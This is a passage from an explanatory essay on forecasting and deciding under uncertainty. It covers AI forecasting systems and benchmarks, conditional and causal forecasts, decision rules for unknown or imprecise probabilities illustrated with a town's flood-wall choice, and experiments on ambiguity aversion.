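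1. It breaks the question into sub-questions, such as whether the port's owner is short of money, and writes search queries for each.
2. It retrieves recent documents and discards those that are old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast from what remains.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If people are betting on the question, the system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders a large disagreement.

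The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01. The AI company xAI tied with Cassi using a simpler method. Its model Grok searched the web, made eight forecasts and averaged them. The forecasting platform Metaculus prompts its own AI forecasters to write down the time remaining, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

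Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If three models give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.117, but their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, but it can score worse than the best forecaster, so adding weak forecasters may do harm. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, a team of all 274 AI entrants did much worse than a team of the best ten.

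In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. Its explanation was that a solution would have to work against more than 200 viruses and win approval, and that people would have to use it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

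AI's speed also lets it replace some human judgement with research. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, doubted in 2025 that AI could match the best human forecasters. He writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that he changed his mind partly because people often rely on judgement only where a proper analysis would take too long. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. De Neufville says such agents still sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their reasoning.

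### How AI caught up

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has compared AI with superforecasters since 2024. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions, half from prediction platforms and half from regularly updated data, such as inflation figures and counts of riots. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Many models had by then overtaken the general public, and a linear extrapolation of past progress suggested that the best AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

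A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that had already matched the superforecasters' score on this benchmark, within the margin of error. By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had also done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Luck could easily explain the remaining differences between these systems and superforecasters, but that doesn't show that they were equally good.

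In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup is open to anyone, so the people who entered were not necessarily the best human forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a stricter test. It picks ten professional forecasters for their records, hides their predictions from the AI systems, and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best systems. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is:

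100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

The AI team averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. If every question had been of this kind, that score would mean the team typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to −1.25 by spring 2026 and −0.26 by summer, and that neither gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

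### Objections to the comparison

ForecastBench's human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that the institute can compare them with newer systems only by extrapolating. The institute acknowledges that extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The Metaculus test avoids some of these problems, because its professionals could discuss the questions and forecast the same ones as the AI team in the same season. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in that contest, but the lead has since almost disappeared over the two 2026 seasons.

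Looking things up also helps with many of the questions. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on questions about regularly updated data. It considers the questions from prediction platforms a better test in some ways. Cassi's system has overtaken the superforecasters' median on these, but Good Judgment points out that looking things up helps with some of them too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Few resemble the unprecedented political situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about.

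The third objection is that AI systems rely on market prices. ForecastBench supplied the current price with its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found that 442 were clearly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, some of the benchmark's own models were little more accurate than a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

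The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this does not make the comparison unfair. Some AI companies also report profits from betting against the market, which they could not have made by copying its prices, although companies that lost money are less likely to publicise their results. Relying on a good market price does no harm where one exists. The town's council has more reason to worry, because no market exists for how often its harbour street will flood.

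### When a conditional probability misleads

A council choosing between flood walls needs to know how likely a flood would be with each one. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another occurs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts there still thought AI was behind the best people at answering conditional questions.

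A conditional forecast can be accurate and still misstate the effect of an act. Suppose 200 towns each had the chance to build a high wall, and researchers count how many flooded over ten years.

| | With a high wall | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed coast | 24 of 80 flooded (30%) | 12 of 20 flooded (60%) |
| Sheltered coast | 1 of 20 flooded (5%) | 8 of 80 flooded (10%) |
| All towns | 25 of 100 flooded (25%) | 20 of 100 flooded (20%) |

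A wall halves the chance of a flood on either kind of coast. But towns with walls flooded more often overall, because most walls were built on exposed coasts. A council that put the overall rates into the expected utility formula, 25 per cent with a wall and 20 per cent without, would wrongly conclude that a wall makes flooding more likely.

What the council needs is a causal forecast, the probability of a flood if someone builds the wall whatever the reasons that led other towns to build theirs. Researchers write this with do(). Half the towns are on each kind of coast, so:

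P(flood if do(wall)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

P(flood if do(no wall)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35

In Alexander's example, voters elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without having caused it. AI could make a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background conditions, then compare cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method would fail if it left out an important condition. It would mislead if it held fixed something that the act itself changes, such as how many people move in behind a new wall.

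### Testing causal forecasts in a game

Nobody can check what would have happened if an election had gone the other way, but in a computer game researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) did this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, by either giving one civilisation 500 gold or changing its government to a republic. Telling nine language models about the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened, on average. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.36 when it had to allow for the new government, while a meaningless condition made almost no difference. Both tests were small pilots.

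Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. They compared games with a real change, such as extra research points, with unchanged games and with games in which the change should have had almost no effect. They scored the predicted effects with:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

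If a change adds 10 to a civilisation's score and a model predicts 25, capture is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. Predicting no effect scores 0. All eleven models scored below 0 in the main setting, from −0.65 to −0.08, so each would have scored higher by predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often exaggerated its size and predicted about as large an effect for empty changes as for real ones. GLM-5.3, the model that best predicted ordinary quantities, was no better than chance at working out the civilisations' hidden traits.

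Lack of knowledge seems to explain part of this. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Because chance affects each game, they thought the highest possible score was 0.39.

Li and colleagues then had four models advise an AI player. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved the player's plans more than advice from Kimi K3, which was better at ordinary forecasts but worse at predicting hidden traits. In one game, Opus 5 corrected the player's assumption that a possible loss was certain and advised spending the remaining gold on one strong defender, which saved two cities. Results from four advisers are only weak evidence of a general pattern, but they are a reason not to choose an adviser by its forecasting rank alone.

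### Ranges, and forecasts decades ahead

Very large errors can also go unnoticed with yes-or-no questions. Two forecasters who both give a 60 per cent chance that an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases a day will get the same Brier score, even if one expects 5,000 cases at worst and the other 5 million. To detect this difference, researchers ask for probabilities across the full range of outcomes and use a score that in effect adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold.

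Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the type of question can reverse the ranking of models. In the strategy game Freeciv, when forecasting 210 turns ahead, more capable models tended to do better on yes-or-no questions but worse on ranges. They traced the problem to growth that speeds up and may then suddenly stop. On simulated epidemics of this kind, more capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth too far, but they made better forecasts when growth was steady before the drop. The pattern also appeared in records of measles, Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its middle estimate still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

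Forecasts usually get worse with distance. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 when looking 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. Real forecasts over decades are much harder to check because researchers would have to wait for the answers. Alexander knows of one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only people. It might be better to test an AI by removing everything it knows about recent decades and asking it to predict them. Until someone does this, four-month contests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for a sea wall that has to last eighty years.

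### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated it in the 2022 tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

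In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these seven mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *'Predatory behavior'*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

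A forecast of 5 per cent for something that happens scores 0.90, but even when forecasters are well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they give a 5 per cent chance will happen. Some experts also regard the many misses about AI as closer to one mistake than to dozens, because they all depend on how fast AI improves. If so, the forecasters' general method may be sound. Others suspect the method is at fault, because it starts from how often something happened in the past and assumes the present is similar. That works for elections and wars, but it will keep producing probabilities that are too low in a field where abilities grow quickly.

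Changing the instructions does not seem to fix this. According to the experts Alexander consulted, AI forecasters that assume fast progress raise all their estimates without working out what would follow from it. They could instead forecast what a policy would do if very capable AI arrived by 2030, but that question is conditional, and it is also causal if the forecast is used to choose the policy.

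## Rules for choosing when probabilities are missing or disputed

The council may never have a probability of fast sea-level rise that all its members trust. It still has to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for this. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of them. The table repeats the net benefit of each wall, in millions, and adds three figures used in the rules.

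| | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise | Worst result | Best result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 60 | −80 | −80 | 100 | 125 |
| High wall | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Staged wall | 70 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

### Rules that use no probabilities

Almost everyone accepts dominance, which means rejecting an option if another is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. It doesn't help the council choose a wall, because in any pair of walls, each does better than the other in at least one future.

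Under the maximin rule, the council chooses the wall with the best worst-case result. That is the high wall, which always yields at least 40 million. Maximin suits a town that could not survive a bad outcome. But it ignores probabilities, so the council would build the high wall even if the chance of a fast rise were one in a million. It would then almost certainly give up 10 or 60 million by not building the low wall.

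The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst results:

score = a × best result + (1 − a) × worst result

The number a runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how optimistic the chooser is. The low wall scores 180a − 80, the high wall 40 + 10a and the staged wall 20 + 50a. The high wall scores highest when a is below 0.5, the staged wall when a is between 0.5 and about 0.77, and the low wall above that. The council cannot work out which value of a to use from measurements of the sea. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. If the staged wall yielded 69 under a middle rise instead of 55, its score would stay the same.

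Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed, the council chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there. Under a fast rise, the high wall does best and yields 45, while the low wall loses 80, so the low wall's regret is 125. The staged wall's regrets are 30, 5 and 25 across the three columns. Its largest regret, 30, is lower than that of either other wall, so the council builds it.

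The council could also satisfice, which means accepting any option that meets a stated threshold. If it demands at least 40 million in every future, only the high wall passes. If it demands 20 million, the staged wall passes too, and the council needs another reason to choose between them. If it wants at least 60 million in any two of the three futures, only the low wall passes. A threshold is easiest to defend when it reflects a real requirement, such as the sum the town must repay on its loan. Policy analysts apply the same idea to thousands of simulated futures.

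A councillor who already favours one of the walls can therefore find a respectable rule that recommends it. The council can guard against this by agreeing on a rule, and on any threshold or value of a, before anyone fills in the table.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose an engineer suggests a storm barrier across the harbour mouth, which would lose 20 million under a slow rise, gain 10 million under a middle one and gain 90 million under a fast one. The best result under a fast rise is now 90 million instead of 45 million, so the regret of every wall in that scenario increases by 45 million.

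| Regret | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| High wall | 60 | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Staged wall | 30 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Barrier | 120 | 50 | 0 | 120 |

The council now builds the high wall instead of the staged one, although neither wall has changed and the rule does not recommend the barrier. Critics think that a choice between two options should not depend on a third that the chooser will reject. A defender can answer that the barrier is relevant because it shows how much the town could have gained under a fast rise. But the council is still open to manipulation, since anyone who wants the high wall can get it by adding an option like the barrier to the list.

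Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and satisficing with a fixed threshold avoid this problem, because the council scores each wall from its own row. They still depend on a good table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that most theoretical work on severe uncertainty concerns the choice itself and offers little advice on which acts and states to list in the table.

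### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Rules without probabilities also discard useful knowledge. The town's scientists may agree that the chance of a fast rise is between 10 and 40 per cent, even if they cannot agree on a figure. The council can then use a set of priors, several probability distributions held at once because the evidence does not single out one. Let p be the chance of a fast rise, and suppose the other two rises share the remaining probability equally. The expected benefits are:

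- Low wall: 80 − 160p
- High wall: 45
- Staged wall: 62.5 − 42.5p

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| High wall | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Staged wall | 58.3 | 51.9 | 45.5 |

The best-known rule for such cases is maxmin expected utility, whose conditions Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. These values are 16 for the low wall, 45 for the high wall and 45.5 for the staged wall, so the council narrowly prefers the staged wall.

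The result depends heavily on where the range ends. If the scientists had put the upper limit at 42 per cent, the staged wall's lowest figure would be about 44.7 and the council would build the high wall. Yet it may be just as hard to set the end of a range from the evidence as to set a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that maxmin gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence and ignores how options do under moderate ones.

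Maxmin expected utility becomes ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one probability distribution. If the council knows nothing and the set contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin, because for each wall, some distribution in the set makes its worst future certain.

Maximality is more permissive. It allows any option unless another has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The staged wall does better than the high wall for every value of p in the range, so the council should reject the high wall. The low wall does better than the staged wall when p is below about 0.15 and worse when p is higher, so the council may build either.

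Being unable to rank the two walls is different from thinking them equally good. If they were equal, an extra million for the low wall would make it the better choice. But even with the extra million, the low wall does worse over most of the range, so the council still can't rank them. Mogensen and Thorstad object that maximality can permit a poor option because of how it does on a small part of the set. The council may build the low wall because it does best at one end of the range, even though it yields only 16 at the other.

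A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. It gives the council the same answer as maximality, but the two can come apart. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. Three of his six bets are enough to show the difference:

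| | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Someone using maxmin expected utility takes the sure payment. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment because it isn't the best choice for any chance of heads. The bet on tails is better when that chance is below 41 per cent, and the mixed bet is better when it is above 35 per cent. Maximality allows the sure payment because neither bet is better across the whole range. But a person can do better than the sure payment by choosing between the two bets at random, with a 20 per cent chance of taking the bet on tails and an 80 per cent chance of taking the mixed bet. That plan is worth 2.40 on average whatever the coin's bias, which Troffaes counts in favour of E-admissibility.

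Permissive rules can leave the council with two walls and no decision. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, treat this as a reason to use two standards. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. A councillor can convince anyone who accepts the scientists' range that the staged wall is better than the high one. Nobody can prove from that range that the staged wall is better or worse than the low one, but the council still has to choose.

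Gilboa and colleagues prove that maxmin expected utility follows if people complete their ranking cautiously, meaning that they choose a certain option whenever nobody can prove that an uncertain one is at least as good. Suppose the national government offers the town a guaranteed benefit of 50 million if it gives up the staged wall. The wall's expected benefit could be anywhere from 45.5 to 58.3 million, so a cautious council accepts the offer. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is demanding. A less cautious council could apply maxmin to a narrower range of distributions or settle on one of them.

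### Giving weights to the probabilities

Maxmin treats the pessimistic scientist's estimate as decisive even if almost everyone thinks it unlikely to be right. The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, allows the council to give each estimate a weight:

value of act A = Σ w(p) × φ(expected utility of A under p)

Here w(p) is the weight on each estimate, and the weights add up to 1. The function φ describes the chooser's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ rises less and less steeply, a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal gain, so the chooser avoids options whose value depends heavily on which estimate is right.

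Suppose the council gives the 10 per cent estimate a weight of 0.9 and the 40 per cent estimate a weight of 0.1. The low wall is worth 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 16 = 59.2 on average and the staged wall 57.0, so a council that is neutral about ambiguity builds the low wall. If φ is the natural logarithm, the low wall scores 4.02 and the staged wall 4.04, so the council builds the staged wall. The low wall scores lower here because its value changes so much between the two estimates.

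As φ bends more sharply, the council's choices approach those of maxmin expected utility over the estimates with any weight. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) call the maxmin family "kinked" because a small change in an option can abruptly change which probability determines its value. They found that no single type of model, whether kinked, φ-based or expected utility, describes everyone's choices.

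The smooth model takes moderate estimates into account, but it requires more information because its weights are in effect probabilities of probabilities. A council whose scientists can't agree on the chance of a fast rise may have just as much trouble agreeing on how likely each scientist is to be right.

### The case for a single probability

Many Bayesians, who represent a person's beliefs with probabilities and update them on evidence, think the council should not use a range at all. One of their arguments comes from Savage's axioms, which are conditions for consistent preferences. People who satisfy these axioms rank all their options and obey the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a result that two acts share in some state should not affect which act a person prefers.

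The rules for sets of priors break at least one of these conditions. Maximality gives up a complete ranking. Maxmin expected utility keeps the ranking but gives up the independence condition, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. An urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls shows why. One ticket pays a prize if the next ball drawn is red, and another pays the same prize if it is black. Someone who knows nothing about the mixture may value the tickets equally but prefer to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, because the coin guarantees an even chance of the prize whatever the mixture.

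Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that if the two tickets are equally good, a coin toss between them is no better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept independence only for mixtures with an option that has the same value in every state, and assumed that people never dislike mixing two equally good options. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives sets of axioms that single out two other rules, maximality and E-admissibility. So the existence of axioms cannot settle the dispute over whether rationality requires Savage's axioms in particular.

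A simpler argument is that people can always make a best guess. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix precise probabilities, but says that policymakers should estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value. Using best estimates gives a definite answer and prevents a council from choosing a range of probabilities to justify the wall it wants.

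Opponents reply that a single figure can be arbitrary. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives an example in their favour before arguing against them. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No number seems to be the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises a similar question about why someone's confidence in more than four degrees of warming by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001.

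Such tiny differences rarely matter, but larger ones can. If the council's best guess is 14 per cent, the low wall is worth 57.6 million and the staged wall 56.6 million. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the town loses about 6 million in expected benefit by building the staged wall. If it is 40 per cent, the town loses almost 30 million by building the low wall. It seems unwise to risk the larger loss for an advantage of 1 million that rests on a guess.

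A Bayesian can answer that a careful best guess already allows for this uncertainty. A council that takes the 40 per cent estimate seriously should raise its best guess. If it thinks every figure between 10 and 40 per cent is equally plausible, its overall probability is 25 per cent, and it should build the staged wall. It will arrive at 14 per cent only if it considers the high figures unlikely. The objection is therefore strongest against people who use one favoured estimate and ignore the rest. But averaging the estimates requires weights, which may also be arbitrary.

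### Losses over a series of choices

Bayesians also argue that people without precise probabilities can do badly over a series of choices, even when each choice looks reasonable. Suppose the town has a contract for the staged wall. Maximality allows it to swap this for a contract for the low wall, since it can't rank the two. It may then pay a million to swap back, because it still can't rank the low wall against a staged wall that costs a million more. After both swaps, the town has its original contract and a million less.

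Elga's version uses two bets on rain. A woman who cares only about money thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10 and 80 per cent. She knows that someone will offer her both bets, one after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Second bet | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
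| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

A woman is offered two bets on rain, one after the other. The first wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry, so taking both guarantees her $5. The first is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40 per cent, so anyone with a single probability takes at least one. But many rules for sets of priors, including maximality, allow her to refuse the first bet and then the second, giving up the certain $5. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

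Defenders of imprecise probabilities could try to rule out refusing both bets, but Elga objects to each way of doing so. The woman could bet as if the chance of rain were 45 per cent, the middle of her range, but then her evidence would determine an exact price for every bet, which was the original complaint about precise probabilities. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she does, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to take the second bet if she refuses the first. Elga objects that the second bet has the same possible payoffs whether or not she took the first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

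The last objection is the most contested. "Resolute" theorists of choice think that people have reason to keep to a good plan because those who do so fare better overall. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that a reasonable rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion. In any case, maximality permits the trades that lose the council a million but doesn't require them, so the council can check its past decisions and refuse to pay for a wall it has just given up.

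Elga also had to correct part of his argument. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and separately Chandler, pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Maxmin expected utility is one, as Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead will accept both bets. She sees that if she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second and gain nothing, but if she accepts the first, she will accept the second to protect herself and will gain $5.

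### Paying to avoid information

Maxmin expected utility has a different problem when people look ahead. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people with precise probabilities who maximise expected utility never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose. They can always ignore it, and they expect to gain if it might lead them to a better choice.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. One holds ten black marbles and the other ten white, and a fair coin decides which urn someone draws from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without information about the urn, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A person who can first learn which urn the coin selected will bet only if it is the black one, and can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

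Now suppose the two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between them. Before anyone learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is still exactly one half, so the bet is still worth 1. Once people know the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this widening "dilation", and it happens whichever urn the coin selects.

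Someone using maxmin expected utility would then refuse the bet, because its lowest expected value is −1. She can foresee this, so she would pay anything up to 1 not to learn which urn it is. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens. The information would do no harm if she could commit to the bet in advance. Similarly, a council using maxmin might pay to put off reading a free report on sea level until it had signed the building contract.

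This is a serious objection to maxmin expected utility, since paying to stay ignorant seems hard to justify when the information is free and the chooser could ignore it. Maximality does better because, as Bradley and Steele prove, it never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits it. They think a rational person may have imprecise probabilities, and they prefer rules that permit such a payment to rules that demand it.

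BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* notes that Bayesians who use precise probabilities and those who use imprecise ones generally end up making the same choices as they gather more of the same kind of evidence. The town may reach agreement sooner. If new measurements raised the bottom of the scientists' range from 10 to 16 per cent, the staged wall would be best at every probability in that range, so maximality, maxmin expected utility and a best guess from anywhere within it would all lead the council to choose that wall.

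## How people and language models choose when the odds are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people treat a known chance and a guess differently, even when their best guess equals the known chance. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces a version of his problem from a 1985 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. Two urns hold 100 balls each, every ball either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player does not know the mix in the other. The player chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

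Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but many prefer the known urn whichever colour it is. Let r and b be the probabilities that such a person gives to red and black in the unknown urn:

prefers the known urn for a bet on red: r < 0.5

prefers the known urn for a bet on black: b < 0.5

These two choices imply that the probabilities of red and black add up to less than 1. But every ball is red or black, so they must add up to exactly 1, and no single probability of red fits both choices. Someone who suspects a trick and thinks the unknown urn has few red balls should want to bet on black from that urn. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

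### When people prefer the unknown urn

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, put a similar choice to a representative sample of 2,991 Americans, who could win $15. Each new question made the known odds worse if the person had just chosen the box with known odds, and better if they had chosen the other box. After up to four rounds, the researchers could estimate the matching probability, the known chance of winning that the person found as good as the unknown one. They also used boxes with ten colours, in which either one colour or nine would win, and asked about an imaginary loss of $15.

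| Bet | Chose known odds | Indifferent | Chose unknown odds | Average matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on 1 colour of 10 | 18.5% | 21.5% | 60.0% | 24.1% |
| Win on 1 colour of 2 | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 48.2% |
| Win on 9 colours of 10 | 57.7% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 71.0% |
| Lose on 1 colour of 2 | 33.6% | 26.9% | 39.6% | 48.6% |

About half the sample therefore avoided the unknown box in the classic problem, but most people preferred it when a win was unlikely. One explanation is that people consider a range of probabilities and give some weight to each end:

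m = α × lowest probability + (1 − α) × highest probability

Here m is the matching probability and α is the weight on the worst case. For a win on one colour in ten, the best-fitting range ran from 6 to 46 per cent, because the box could hold far more winning balls than expected but only a few fewer. With α at 0.56, m is 0.56 × 6 + 0.44 × 46, or about 24 per cent. For nine colours in ten, the range is 54 to 94 per cent and m is about 72 per cent. The same mild pessimism can therefore put m above 10 per cent in the first case and below 90 per cent in the second. The researchers fitted the formula to these answers, which partly explains the close match. But maxmin expected utility, which puts all the weight on the lowest probability, described the answers badly.

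Individual answers were also unreliable. When the researchers asked two more questions to check consistency, 42 per cent of people contradicted an earlier choice at least once.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, compared gains and losses more carefully. Each of their 501 participants faced only one kind of bet and picked a winning colour before hearing the rules, so nobody could suspect a rigged bag. In the conditions with only gains or only losses, between 63 and 78 per cent were close to neutral. Only 10 per cent were neutral in the American survey's classic problem, but that survey counted people as neutral only if they chose "Indifferent", whereas Kocher and colleagues included anyone whose matching probability was within a few percentage points of neutral. Many people may prefer known odds but not be willing to give up much for them.

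The participants who were not neutral showed a fourfold pattern. They avoided unknown odds for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and preferred them for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) found a similar pattern in bets on stock indices, so it isn't limited to urn experiments.

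A flood is usually an unlikely loss, so the fourfold pattern suggests that some councillors would accept a higher known risk to avoid an unknown one. The evidence for this is weak. Only about 25 of Kocher and colleagues' participants who faced an unlikely loss clearly preferred either known or unknown odds. When all 73 in that condition chose directly between the two, 63 per cent took the unknown odds.

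People's choices also depend on how much they know, or think they know, about the subject. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported in 1991 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about football or politics preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a lottery with the same probability of winning. People who felt ignorant of the subject preferred the lottery. An engineer and a shopkeeper on the council could therefore react differently to the same uncertain estimate of sea-level rise.

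### Consistency across many choices

Ellsberg's problem can reveal one contradiction in a person's choices. Dembo and colleagues looked for contradictions across 50 choices by each of 154 people, using data that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each round, a person divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known one-in-three chance, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in proportions the participants weren't told. Prices changed every round. Another 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that each account had a one-in-three chance.

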